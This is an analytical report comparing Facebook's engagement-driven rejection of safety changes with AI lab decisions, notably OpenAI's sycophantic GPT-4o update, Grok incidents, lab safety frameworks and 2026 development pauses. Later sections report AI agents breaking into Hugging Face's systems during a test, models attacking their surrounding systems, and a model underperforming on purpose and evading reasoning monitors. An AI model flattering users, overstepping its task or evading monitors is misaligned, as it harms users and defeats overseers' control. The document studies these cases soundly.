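The upstream term covers the user's own predicted reactions, and "downstream MSI" refers to the downstream term. An ordinary demotion lowers γ₁ for a post that looks bad. The disputed method lowered γ₂, which also demoted harmless posts that people were likely to share. The employee argued that Facebook would remove more bad material for the same loss of engagement by strengthening its ordinary demotions.

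A colleague replied that Facebook's detection of misinformation was "awful", so the company could not simply demote misinformation more strongly. The author accepted that the method had a purpose but suspected another reason for its odd design. He thought staff proposed changes that were nominally about giving users what they valued because it was hard to get approval for stronger demotions of harmful posts. If he was right, the difficulty of getting approval led to some of the weak proposals that reviewers then had grounds to reject.

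Fear of political backlash explains several cases better than growth does, including most of the disputes of 2017 and 2018. In October 2020, another employee wrote, without mentioning engagement, that executives had repeatedly stifled promising safety changes, often because they feared how the public and politicians would respond, and had rolled back some safeguards that already worked.

Zhang also doubted that engagement explained the delays she encountered. In testimony transcribed in *Facebook whistleblower Sophie Zhang testifies to UK Parliament* (Hendrix, 2021), she said that the fake accounts were a minuscule share of activity on Facebook, so removing them would have barely affected engagement. She blamed the low priority given to removing them and perhaps politics. Fake accounts directly linked to a politician were often harder to remove than others, and the staff who made and enforced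 the rules also had to keep governments friendly. Her evidence is a useful check on Haugen's because she was just as critical of the company and had no reason to excuse it.

Facebook's leaders may also have believed what they said about free expression. Horwitz, a critic of the company, says Zuckerberg "desperately does not want to control speech online". One colleague complained in reply to the departing employee's memo that Facebook already infringed too much on free speech, and the employee agreed that the tradeoff was hard. Samidh Chakrabarti, who had led civic integrity, thought the company could not avoid judging content. Warzel's *The Algorithm Tweaks Won't Save Us* paraphrases him as arguing that encouraging good interactions requires a view of which content is good and which is bad.

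Concern for free speech is a reason to oppose removing posts, and perhaps demoting them, but it gives little reason to oppose private accounts for teenagers, a limit on friend requests or a smaller boost for live video. Facebook also resisted or reversed these kinds of changes, and the growth explanation is much stronger in those cases.

Warzel doubts any of these changes would have helped much. He thinks a platform as large as Facebook will cause harm however it adjusts its ranking. That might be true of political division, but it is too pessimistic about narrower harms, such as strangers messaging children.

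### What leakers and lawyers leave out

We can't tell from the public record how often growth metrics won, although "kept winning" implies that they won often. Suppose a company considers 100 safety changes, launches 80 and rejects 20. A disillusioned employee copies files on 15 of the rejected changes and 5 of the launched ones. Readers of those files would think the company rejected 75% of its safety changes, when it rejected 20%. Lawyers for injured users have even less reason to include the changes that launched.

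Haugen searched well beyond her own job, which made her collection broader but not random. Safety changes that launch also cause less argument, so employees write fewer angry posts that could leak. Cunningham and colleagues report that most large platforms give substantial weight to quality in ranking. This implies that they routinely accept less engagement, at least in the short run, but such decisions rarely become news.

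The record also leaves out defeats. Staff who expect a refusal may weaken a proposal before anyone reviews it, as the "Bad for the World" team did, or never write it down. Even a complete list of the launch reviews would not include the original ideas.

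## Has an AI lab made the same kind of decision?

OpenAI made a similar decision about ChatGPT in April 2025. It launched an update that test users liked, although the staff responsible for the chatbot's tone thought something was wrong with it. The update flattered people so heavily that OpenAI began withdrawing it three days after the launch. As at Facebook, good results from an A/B test outweighed a warning that was harder to measure. But Facebook rejected a safety measure that its staff had built, while OpenAI released a flawed product and publicly called the launch a mistake about a week later.

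Most of the details come from two sources. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* is OpenAI's postmortem, published on May 2, 2025. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times article, draws on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, some of whom spoke with the company's approval and others anonymously.

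### How OpenAI built and chose the update

GPT-4o was ChatGPT's default model, and OpenAI had made five major updates to its personality and helpfulness in a year. For each update, staff first trained the model on examples of good answers. They then used reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers to a prompt, reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The signals include whether an answer is correct, safe and helpful, and whether users like it.

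The April update combined several changes that had looked beneficial individually, including better use of ChatGPT's memory of past conversations. Another change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. OpenAI later concluded that the changes together had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, the tendency to flatter and agree with users at the expense of truth or their welfare.

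Engineers made many candidate versions, each with a slightly different recipe, and kept the handful that scored highest on tests of intelligence and safety. OpenAI then A/B tested these on a small number of users, and a version that staff called HH won. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users preferred HH's answers and were more likely to come back to ChatGPT daily.

HH still had to pass what OpenAI calls a "vibe check". Members of Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, talked to HH and found it too eager to keep the conversation going and to praise the user. According to three employees, the team set up a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy. OpenAI launched HH anyway, on April 24 and 25, because of the "positive signals" from test users.

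Complaints began immediately. When one user jokingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025), by four former US government technologists, collects more worrying reports. In one, a user said they had stopped taking medication and were hearing radio signals through the walls, and ChatGPT replied that it was proud of them.

Late on Sunday, April 27, OpenAI tried to reduce the flattery by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, GG, which took about 24 hours.

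### Did anyone warn about flattery?

The two accounts differ on the warning. OpenAI says nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing, but some testers were more concerned about a change in tone and style, and some said the model "felt" slightly off. The employees who spoke to The New York Times remember that a team had identified the problem and was discussing it by name.

Both accounts could be true if the team's concern reached the people making the decision only as a vague complaint about tone. Excessive praise is a fault of tone, so one colleague could have taken the concern as a safety warning and another as a matter of taste. The messages in the Slack channel would settle this, but neither account quotes them. OpenAI had an interest in describing the warning as vague, and the employees already knew how the launch had turned out when they spoke.

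The accounts also differ on the "positive signals". In its postmortem, OpenAI wrote that its A/B tests measure thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback, preferences between answers, and "usage patterns", but did not specify which of these favored HH. According to the employees, one signal that favored HH was the rate at which people returned. That metric had become an important measure under Nick Turley, a product manager who joined OpenAI in 2022 and became head of ChatGPT in 2025. Turley said it was controversial when the company began tracking usage closely in early 2023, because researchers had previously cared about whether a demonstration was impressive, not how many people used it.

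So an engagement metric helped HH win. But users also preferred its answers, and neither account shows that HH would have failed without its return rate. The evidence that growth decided the matter is therefore weaker than in Instagram's dispute over private accounts, where employees gave growth as the reason in internal messages.

OpenAI ran some safety tests that could block a launch, but they mostly covered direct harm by malicious users. It had no pre-launch test for sycophancy, even though its published rules for model behavior, the Model Spec, told models to avoid it. Hill and Valentino-DeVries note that Anthropic, an OpenAI rival, had developed such a test in 2022. A guardrail metric for sycophancy would have given the Model Behavior team a number to weigh against the A/B test results.

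The software developer Simon Willison thought OpenAI's biggest mistake was trusting automated tests and A/B tests over its expert testers' "vibe check" (Willison (2025), in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*). He was right about this launch. Whether testers' unease should generally outweigh the other tests depends on how often they feel uneasy about a model that turns out to be fine, and OpenAI has published no figures on this.

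### How one bias entered twice

User approval helped to train HH and then helped to judge it. Suppose the training reward for an answer has this simplified form:

reward = (1 − a) × quality + a × approval

Quality stands for the primary reward signal, approval is the chance of a thumbs-up, and *a* is how much approval counts. OpenAI has not published its real formula or weights, so the numbers here are invented. A user asks about a bad business plan, and the model can criticize it honestly or praise it:

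| Answer | Quality | Approval | Reward if a = 0.2 | Reward if a = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest criticism | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.74 | 0.62 |
| Praise | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.62 | 0.66 |

Training makes honest criticism more likely at the lower weight and praise more likely at the higher one, although nobody has decided that the model should flatter people. The company then runs an A/B test that counts thumbs-up clicks, and the flattering model wins 70% to 50%. The test can't expose the mistake because it measures the same thing that caused it. Testing several candidates makes this worse, since the one that flatters most has an advantage.

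Social media platforms have a milder form of the problem, since they use engagement both to rank posts and to help judge changes to the ranking. It is milder because a feed can only choose among posts people have written, while a chatbot can learn to write whatever earns approval.

The flattery is also harder to remove. Facebook could set the weight of the angry face to zero and leave the rest of its formula alone. A trained model has no separate setting for flattery, because training adjusts the same numbers that give the model its other abilities. OpenAI could change the model's instructions quickly, but undoing the training meant going back to an older model or training a new one.

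Approval also depends on when the company asks for it. OpenAI admitted in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". Fortune quoted a comment suggesting that users probably prefer flattering answers in a side-by-side comparison but hate flattery when it is everywhere. This may explain why people liked HH in the test and complained about it after the launch. Alternatively, the people who complained may not have been typical, and most users may have kept liking HH. That would be more worrying, because no amount of ordinary user feedback would have revealed the problem.

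### The version that OpenAI restored

The version of ChatGPT that OpenAI restored, a March update called GG, had the same problem. Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote at the time that "the last couple of" GPT-4o updates had been too sycophantic, and GG was one of them. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI kept GG because going back to an older version would have lost GG's gains in math, science and coding.

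In March, Altman and other OpenAI leaders also began receiving strange emails from people who said that ChatGPT understood them in a way no person ever had. Altman asked colleagues to look into it. OpenAI was already searching conversations for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, but not yet for signs of self-harm or distress.

The New York Times found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine were hospitalized and three died. One was Adam Raine, a California teenager who in March had begun talking to the chatbot about suicide. ChatGPT sometimes suggested a crisis hotline, but it also discouraged him from confiding in his family. He died about two weeks before HH launched, so his conversations were with earlier versions. After his parents sued in August, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards could "degrade" in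 long conversations.

A collection of cases like this cannot show how often ChatGPT caused a crisis, because people who are already unwell may turn to it more. OpenAI had tried to study the question more systematically with the MIT Media Lab. In *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) used software to search more than 3 million conversations for emotional content, without anyone reading them. They also surveyed 4,076 users and ran a 28-day randomized trial with 981 people.

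Most of the conversations were neutral or practical, and a small number of users had a disproportionate share of the emotional ones. In both the platform data and the trial, the heaviest users showed more signs of emotional dependence and socialized less. The researchers randomly assigned features such as voice or text, but people largely decided for themselves how much to use the chatbot, so heavy use may have made people lonelier, or lonely people may have used ChatGPT more.

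Even so, the result should have made OpenAI cautious about return rates. A user might come back every day because ChatGPT is useful or because they have become dependent on it, and the metric counts both as success. An average also hides the small group at risk. After releasing its next model, OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and 0.15% showed heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. With 800 million weekly users, those shares would be about 560,000 and 1.2 million people. Software picked out these signs in conversations. They are not diagnoses, and they don't show that ChatGPT was the cause.

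### What became of the promises?

OpenAI's most important promise in the postmortem was to treat problems such as sycophancy, deception and unreliability as reasons to block a launch. It would do this based on "proxy measurements or qualitative signals", even when A/B tests looked good. It also promised to announce subtle updates and list their known limitations. The table compares its other main promises with what it reported later.

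| Promise in spring 2025 | What OpenAI reported later |
|---|---|
| Block launches over the model's behavior | Its later statements on GPT-4o name no launch blocked for this reason |
| Test for sycophancy before launch | It published sycophancy scores for GPT-5 in August 2025 |
| Give much more weight to long-term satisfaction | It said in August 2025 that it had changed how it used feedback, without details |
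| Sometimes let volunteers try an "alpha" version first | Its later statements on GPT-4o do not mention this |

The first promise is hard to check from outside. If OpenAI holds back a model because the testers dislike it, the public may never hear about it, so the lack of an example doesn't prove that OpenAI broke its word. In a July 2025 brief, Georgetown Law pointed out that the company had published no technical details of its fixes and had not arranged for anyone independent to verify them. It also asked who had authorized the April launch. Neither the postmortem nor The New York Times names that person.

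There is better evidence on testing. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and made it the default. Its system card, the safety report published with a major model, lists a sycophancy score of 0.052 for GPT-5's main version and 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o (lower is better). That October, OpenAI said it would add emotional reliance to its standard safety tests for future models.

Outsiders also found an improvement. Common Sense Media, a group that reviews technology for families, worked with Stanford psychiatrists to compare GPT-5 with GPT-4o. They found GPT-5 was better at detecting mental health problems and gave more specific advice, but could not pick up harmful patterns over a long conversation. OpenAI replied that it had made its safeguards more reliable in long conversations. The MIT lab that worked on the earlier study also found GPT-5 much better in simulated crises, though still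 weak when users said they felt addicted to chatbots.

### Code Orange

On August 4, 2025, a few days before GPT-5 came out, OpenAI published *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025). The company said that it did not measure success by time spent or clicks, and that less time in the product was often a sign that it had worked. It said it did pay attention to whether people returned each day, week or month, because this showed that ChatGPT was useful. It also began reminding people to take breaks during long sessions.

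OpenAI gives up less with this statement than it seems to, because return visits are usually a more valuable metric than visit length, even for social media companies. In OpenAI's defense, a subscription business has less reason than an advertising business to prolong each visit, and people do return to useful tools.

In October, Turley declared a "Code Orange" in a message to all employees. Four people with access to OpenAI's Slack told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that Turley said the company faced its greatest competitive pressure ever and that the new, safer chatbot was not connecting with users. The message linked to a memo whose goals included raising daily active users by 5% by the end of the year. OpenAI spokesperson Hannah Wong said the company was building ChatGPT to help users thrive, and defended tracking return rates on the same grounds as the August statement.

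A growth goal puts pressure on safety measures. Meta had rejected private accounts for teenagers because of a loss forecast for five years ahead, and a manager with less than three months to gain 5% would notice a much smaller loss. But the goal does not show that OpenAI sacrificed any safety measure to meet it, since the company could have attracted users with a faster or more accurate chatbot.

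The Information reported that growth targets had also begun to affect training. According to The Decoder's summary, engagement metrics were taking precedence in the final stage, when OpenAI tunes how a model deals with users, and some employees objected. One visible result was that ChatGPT often ended an answer with several suggestions for what to ask next. This account is secondhand and does not show how much weight the metrics had. If it is accurate, OpenAI was again using a measure of use to shape the model as well as to evaluate it.

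Competition from Google then led Altman to declare a "code red" in December. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI CEO Urges ‘Code Red’ ChatGPT Push as Rivals Move In* (2025), he called for a surge of work on ChatGPT and delayed other projects, including advertising. The Wall Street Journal reported that he wanted "better use of user signals". Futurism's *Sweating AI Bullets* took this to mean more engagement, even if it led to more sycophancy. The phrase alone doesn't establish that, because user signals can also reveal errors. But thumbs-up clicks are user signals too, and they had contributed to the sycophancy problem in April.

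OpenAI replied publicly with a post by Turley about making ChatGPT more capable, continuing to grow, and making it feel "more intuitive and personal", according to Axios' *The 3 things keeping OpenAI's Sam Altman up at night* (2025). Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Misses Its Own User and Sales Goals, WSJ Reports* (2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that the company still missed its target of one billion weekly users by the end of 2025.

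### Users who wanted GPT-4o back

Some of the pressure against the safer model came from users. When OpenAI introduced GPT-5, it immediately cut off access to GPT-4o, which Platformer described as leading to a large backlash. Many people found the new model cold, and some felt they had lost a friend. Within days, Altman restored GPT-4o for paying customers. In mid-October, he said that OpenAI had been able to "mitigate the serious mental health issues". Users could then choose a friendlier personality for the newer model, and OpenAI planned to allow erotic conversations for adults.

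OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13, 2026. OpenAI (2026) explained that newer models now offered the warmth people had missed, and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) estimated that this was about 100,000 people. OpenAI had restored GPT-4o only for paying customers, so the percentage understates its popularity among people who could choose it. The announcement does not mention safety as a reason for retiring the model.

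OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* confirms that developers could still reach the model through the company's paid API. Some users tried to rebuild their companion that way. A psychologist told Quiroz-Gutierrez that a friendly chatbot may help isolated people practice social skills, but that losing one could feel like losing a friend. Users' attachment is a reason to be careful about withdrawing a model, and also to test for dependence before launching one, because fixing the problem later hurts the people who rely on the model most.

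### The lawsuits over ChatGPT

State governments have started to treat ChatGPT as they treated Instagram. Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI on June 1, 2026 (Florida Attorney General's *Complaint*). Fox Business' *5 most explosive claims from Florida's lawsuit against OpenAI, Sam Altman* reports the allegations that OpenAI rushed the original launch of GPT-4o to beat Google and that Altman personally overruled safety staff. That launch was in May 2024, so it was a separate decision from the one about HH.

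Eleven days later, 42 attorneys general demanded records on sycophancy and on how OpenAI keeps users engaged, according to *42 States Subpoena OpenAI, Days After Its Trillion-Dollar IPO Filing* (Harvey, 2026). On October 14, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate but coordinated lawsuits. They mainly allege that OpenAI called ChatGPT safe when it was not, especially for children. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the states also cite sycophancy and the imitation of human emotion as evidence that OpenAI manipulated users to increase engagement and dependence.

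The known facts about HH support only part of that claim. An engagement metric did favor a sycophantic version, and OpenAI launched it. But OpenAI's own rules discouraged sycophancy, and it withdrew the update within days, so it seems more likely that OpenAI didn't notice or take seriously what the metrics were rewarding than that it planned to flatter people. OpenAI's later decisions may be more useful to the states, because by then it knew that pursuing user approval could make a model sycophantic.

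OpenAI said it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wanted rules for the whole industry, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). It told the Associated Press that teenagers spend less than 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT on average (Levy (2026), in *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*). That is well below Instagram's average, but an average gives little information about the few heavy users who worried OpenAI's own researchers.

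Politics may also play a part. Seven of the eight attorneys general are Republicans. When Texas sued on October 23, *Ken Paxton sues ChatGPT-maker OpenAI* (Klibanoff, 2026) reported that Elon Musk, whose AI company competes with OpenAI, was funding the attorney general's campaign for the US Senate. This is a reason to examine the allegations carefully, but it doesn't make them false.

### Meta's chatbots and Grok

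Other companies have made comparable choices, though their cases are less similar to Facebook's or have weaker evidence. In August 2025, Reuters published parts of Meta's internal rules for what its chatbots could say. The rules, more than 200 pages long, allowed chatbots to have romantic or sensual conversations with children. Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff had approved them, as had its chief ethicist. Meta confirmed that the document was genuine and removed the passages after Reuters asked about them. Its spokesman, Andy Stone, said the passages were erroneous and inconsistent with Meta's policies.

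In Meta's case, the internal review approved the harmful rule, and no one has reported an objection that executives overruled. The connection between the rule and engagement depends on unnamed sources, who told Reuters that Mark Zuckerberg had scolded managers for being too cautious about chatbot companions and had complained that safety restrictions made the chatbots boring. Meta declined to comment on this. If the sources are right, staff knew what the chief executive wanted before they wrote or reviewed any rules.

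The chatbot Grok, made by Musk's company xAI, replies to posts on the social network X. In July 2025 it praised Hitler and repeated extremist views. xAI apologized and blamed a change, live for 16 hours, that included instructions to keep replies engaging and not to be afraid of offending people. xAI said it had removed these instructions, which in some cases had led Grok to ignore its core values in order to be engaging. This is an unusually direct admission that a push for engagement caused harm, but no one has reported that staff warned against the change.

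A later Grok case looks more like Facebook's. Around the start of 2026, users had Grok produce sexualized images of real people, including some who appeared to be children. Citing people familiar with the discussions, The Washington Post reported that safety staff at X had repeatedly warned managers about such images while Musk was promoting a metric called "user active seconds". Musk said he knew of no naked images of minors made by Grok, and that Grok refuses illegal requests. X then stopped Grok from editing photos to show real people in revealing clothes. No published document shows that the metric was why managers failed to act on the warnings.

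## Who can stop a release inside an AI lab?

At OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, safety staff test new models and give advice, and senior executives decide whether to release them. OpenAI also has a committee of directors that can halt a release. OpenAI and Anthropic both delayed training in 2026 on safety grounds and lost time to their rivals. But the companies announced and defended those delays, so the cases don't show whether anyone could have imposed a delay on a chief executive who objected.

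### Who tests, advises and decides

Each company has published a frontier safety framework, which sets out the dangerous capabilities it tests for and what must happen when a model reaches them. The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, from April 2025, covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI systems that improve themselves. If a model reaches the "High" level for any of these, OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before releasing it. At the "Critical" level, OpenAI also needs them during development, whether or not it plans a release.

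OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a second set of rules published in May 2026 to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union, describes the testing. Staff begin with quick tests that can help rule out a dangerous capability but can't prove that a model has one. For stronger evidence, they use expert testers inside and outside the company. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI leaders from different departments, then reviews the findings and the planned safeguards. OpenAI explained in 2025 that the group judges how much risk remains and advises OpenAI's leadership on whether the model is safe enough to release. The leadership can reject that advice, so the group, like the five Instagram departments that wanted private accounts for teenagers, has no authority to block a decision.

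The other labs use different names for similar steps:

| Lab | Who tests | Who recommends | Who decides | Who can overrule | Who can change the rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Safety staff, sometimes outsiders | Safety Advisory Group | The chief executive or a delegate | The board's Safety and Security Committee | The leadership, on the advisory group's advice |
| Anthropic | Safety staff, sometimes outsiders | Responsible Scaling Officer | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | The board | The board, after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust |
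| Google DeepMind | Safety staff, sometimes outsiders | Staff who write a safety case | An internal governance body | Not stated | The company |
| Meta | Internal and outside experts | The same experts | Senior executives | Not stated | The company |

Of the four companies' frameworks, only Anthropic's makes a safety officer a joint decision-maker. That officer, the Responsible Scaling Officer, is a senior executive in charge of the framework, so the arrangement does not give the testing staff a veto. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust has no financial stake in the company and was set up to choose a majority of its directors. A safety case is a written argument that a model's remaining risk is acceptable. The entries for Google DeepMind and Meta follow the frameworks they published in September and February 2025, respectively.

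A safety team that can block a release under the current rules also needs some protection against changes to those rules. At OpenAI, the advisory group, the heads of safety and preparedness, the general counsel and several other executives may propose changes to the 2026 framework. The legal department decides which changes are needed. Important changes go to the board's Safety and Security Committee "for oversight", and OpenAI must publish them with its reasons within 30 days. Directors can object, but the framework does not require their approval.

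OpenAI can also relax its requirements without rewriting them. The Preparedness Framework allows it to lower its safeguards if a rival releases a comparably dangerous model without comparable protection. OpenAI must first conclude that this would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and it must announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. These are real conditions, but OpenAI itself judges whether it has met them, probably while it is losing customers to that rival.

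### Everyday behavior gets a weaker review

The frameworks were poorly suited to the flattering version of GPT-4o. One example of severe harm in OpenAI's 2026 framework is a single incident that kills more than 50 people or causes $1 billion in damage. If a chatbot encourages dependence, the harm is spread over many private conversations, and there may never be a single incident close to that size.

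The same framework covers "harmful manipulation", but mainly in the form of organized campaigns such as election interference. OpenAI says its approach to this risk is still exploratory, and that monitoring after release is often better than testing beforehand. A year earlier, it had stopped treating mass manipulation as a critical risk, according to Fortune's *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (2025). Google DeepMind, by contrast, added a threshold in September 2025 for models that could systematically change people's beliefs and behavior in high-stakes situations.

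OpenAI's argument is reasonable for influence campaigns, because a test before launch can't show who will misuse a model or how many fake accounts they will run. The argument is much weaker for flattery, which a company can measure before launch, as OpenAI has done since GPT-5. If a company waits for monitoring to detect it, its users will be the first to suffer.

None of the four frameworks gives safety staff the right to stop a model because it flatters people or keeps them talking. Ordinary launch reviews therefore have to deal with this behavior, which is the kind engagement metrics are most likely to reward. OpenAI promised to let concerns about such behavior block a launch, but it did not say who could enforce that promise.

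A more recent launch suggests how the priorities differ. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) lists the seven most important safety facts about GPT-6 Astra, released that September. Most concern cyberattacks, attempts to get around safeguards, and unauthorized actions by the model. One covers responses to risky requests and to users under 18, but none mentions sycophancy or emotional dependence. Those priorities are defensible for a model with unusual hacking abilities, and OpenAI may have tested for both problems anyway, but the summary doesn't show whether they had become better or worse.

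### The committee that can overrule the chief executive

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee has more formal power to stop a release than any other body at the four labs. Zico Kolter, a computer science professor at Carnegie Mellon University, chairs it. Sam Altman, the chief executive, was an original member but left in 2024, so he no longer helps supervise his own decisions.

The committee's powers became firmer in October 2025, when OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public mission. The attorneys general of Delaware and California, who had been reviewing the change, agreed not to oppose it on certain conditions. OpenAI's nonprofit foundation kept control of the business, and the committee remained part of the foundation's board. The committee can require safety measures, including halting a release, even if a model is within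 the framework's risk thresholds. On questions of safety and security, the business's directors may consider only its mission, not shareholders' returns.

The words "even if" mean the committee doesn't have to show that a model could help build a weapon, so it could in principle stop the release of a model that encourages dependence. Facebook's integrity staff had no such body above Mark Zuckerberg to appeal to.

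The committee's weakness is that its members are not present when staff argue about a model, so they rely on the company to tell them about a problem in time. Most of the foundation's directors also sat on the business's board when OpenAI made the agreements, although Kolter did not. Directors may also find it hard to use their legal powers. In November 2023 OpenAI's board fired Altman on a Friday and rehired him within the week (Parekh, 2026, *‘All Together Now’ in AI*). Most employees had threatened to leave. The episode shows that employees and investors can defeat a decision that the directors had the legal right to make. It doesn't prove that the committee would give way, because stopping one model would be a much smaller step than firing the chief executive.

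### Dissolved teams and departures

The committee and the advisory group depend on the people who test the models, and OpenAI has reorganized those people several times. In July 2023 it created a "superalignment" team to work out how to control AI systems smarter than humans, and promised it a fifth of the computing power the company had secured. The team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote publicly that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had struggled to get computing power. Soon afterward he joined Anthropic, a competitor. Later that year OpenAI also broke up its AGI Readiness team, which had advised on how well prepared the company and the world were for very powerful AI.

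The fate of a third team is in dispute. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, at the end of July 2026. TNW repeated the report in *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026), then added OpenAI's denial and admitted that it should have asked for comment first. Both sides agree that senior staff now handle biological risk and cyber risk separately. OpenAI says they all report to Saachi Jain, its head of safety. The Financial Times has not withdrawn its story.

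Who the staff report to matters more than whether their team is described as "disbanded". If they report to a head of safety, they have kept the main advantage of a central team. But TNW points out that no single team now sees all the risks together. Dylan Scandinaro, who had run Preparedness since February, moved to a narrower job on the implications of self-improving AI. Facebook made a similar change when it divided its civic integrity team among three groups.

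Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's previous head of safety, left in July as the company moved safety work back into its research division. Chloé Bakalar, who led its work on ethics, and Josh Achiam, its chief futurist, have also left. Their departures are weak evidence by themselves, since Business Insider counted twelve executives who left OpenAI in 2026, including several from sales and operations.

David Robinson's departure is more informative because he explained it. Digital Market Reports wrote in October 2026 that Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, called the company's culture "broken" when he resigned. OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and slows down when necessary, and it had slowed down two months earlier. Robinson's charge about the culture is harder for outsiders to check, but his work on the safety findings for each release put him in a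 good position to notice how seriously his colleagues took them.

In June 2026, Meta hired a group of safety specialists from Virtue AI, a startup that worked on the security of AI systems, and let them go about four months later. Gold (2026) reports in *Meta parts ways with Virtue AI* that Meta blamed clashing work styles and said its AI division remained focused on safety. Their departure may have had nothing to do with authority.

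### What OpenAI and Anthropic held back in 2026

Organization charts are a limited guide to authority. It is more useful to look at what a lab has given up. OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed these delays and limits in the second half of 2026:

| Lab | What it held back | For how long | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Research runs in which frontier models could execute code or use the internet | Resumed one by one after individual checks | Delays to research |
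| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on its latest models meant for release | Two weeks | Delays to research and to Astra |
| OpenAI | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Until August 28 | Delay to later versions of Astra |
| OpenAI | Astra's most advanced cyber abilities | Open only to selected testers at first | Less use by legitimate security staff |
| Anthropic | Pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model | At least six weeks, from November to January | Part of any lead over rivals |
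| Anthropic | General release of new frontier models | Until its filters against misuse improve | Lost or later sales, with no published figure |
| Anthropic | Use of each new frontier model to improve later ones | 14 days | Slower research |

OpenAI's delays followed two events. During a test of hacking skills, its AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Then, on the night of August 6, OpenAI concluded from tests that it could not rule out that Astra had "Critical" cyber capabilities. A model reaches that level if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published the next day, OpenAI said it was pausing any internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements.

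OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed the two-week training pause on August 18. It said the new security work had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". Monitoring alone added roughly 20% to the computing power needed to run the models it covered. These delays and added computing needs are significant for a company that had declared a "Code Orange" over competition the year before.

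The framework seems to have had an effect. According to Fortune (2026), it committed OpenAI to pausing development once a model reached the Critical threshold, and OpenAI acted before it was sure that Astra had done so. But the pause was narrower than Fortune's description suggests. Astra work that met the new requirements continued, and OpenAI moved the rest to more secure systems, giving priority to safety research. It restarted the large training run ten days after announcing that the run was on hold. On September 1 it confirmed that Astra met the threshold, and it released the model two days later, 27 days after the first public warning.

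A short delay can be enough if the company fixes the problem. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra refused 91.5% of a set of requests meant to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also built a test based on the Hugging Face incident, which tempted models to attack the surrounding systems instead of solving their assigned task. Sol tried to do this in 56% of the tests when its production safeguards were off, while Astra never did.

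However, one safety measure, monitorability, got worse. OpenAI monitors the reasoning that a model writes out as it works, and Astra was less likely than Sol to include incriminating information in that reasoning. When testers told Astra to hide what it was doing, it could underperform on purpose without the monitors noticing, and could sometimes evade them during sabotage tasks. OpenAI disclosed this and released the model, arguing that the results came mainly from tests in which it had told the model to misbehave. That is a fair point about how likely the behavior is, but the decline in monitorability still did not work as a guardrail metric, even on a release that OpenAI treated with unusual caution.

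### Who made OpenAI's decisions?

OpenAI has not named the person or group that ordered the pauses. Its four posts about Astra between August 7 and September 3 do not mention the Safety Advisory Group or the Safety and Security Committee, though both may have been closely involved. This omission makes it impossible to tell whether safety staff persuaded reluctant executives or everyone agreed. Agreement would be much weaker evidence of the staff's authority.

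OpenAI says it stopped the riskiest research runs immediately after the Hugging Face incident, which came weeks before the reported breakup of the Preparedness team. TNW dates the restraint to August, after the reported breakup, which is therefore only partly right. The order of events doesn't show that the team was unnecessary.

OpenAI gave some staff a clear power to stop work. If its monitoring system finds a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams. They are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. They therefore need proof to continue, whereas staff in Facebook's launch reviews needed proof to stop a launch. OpenAI also introduced an alignment test, which checks whether a model behaves as intended. A model must pass this test before employees can use the model internally.

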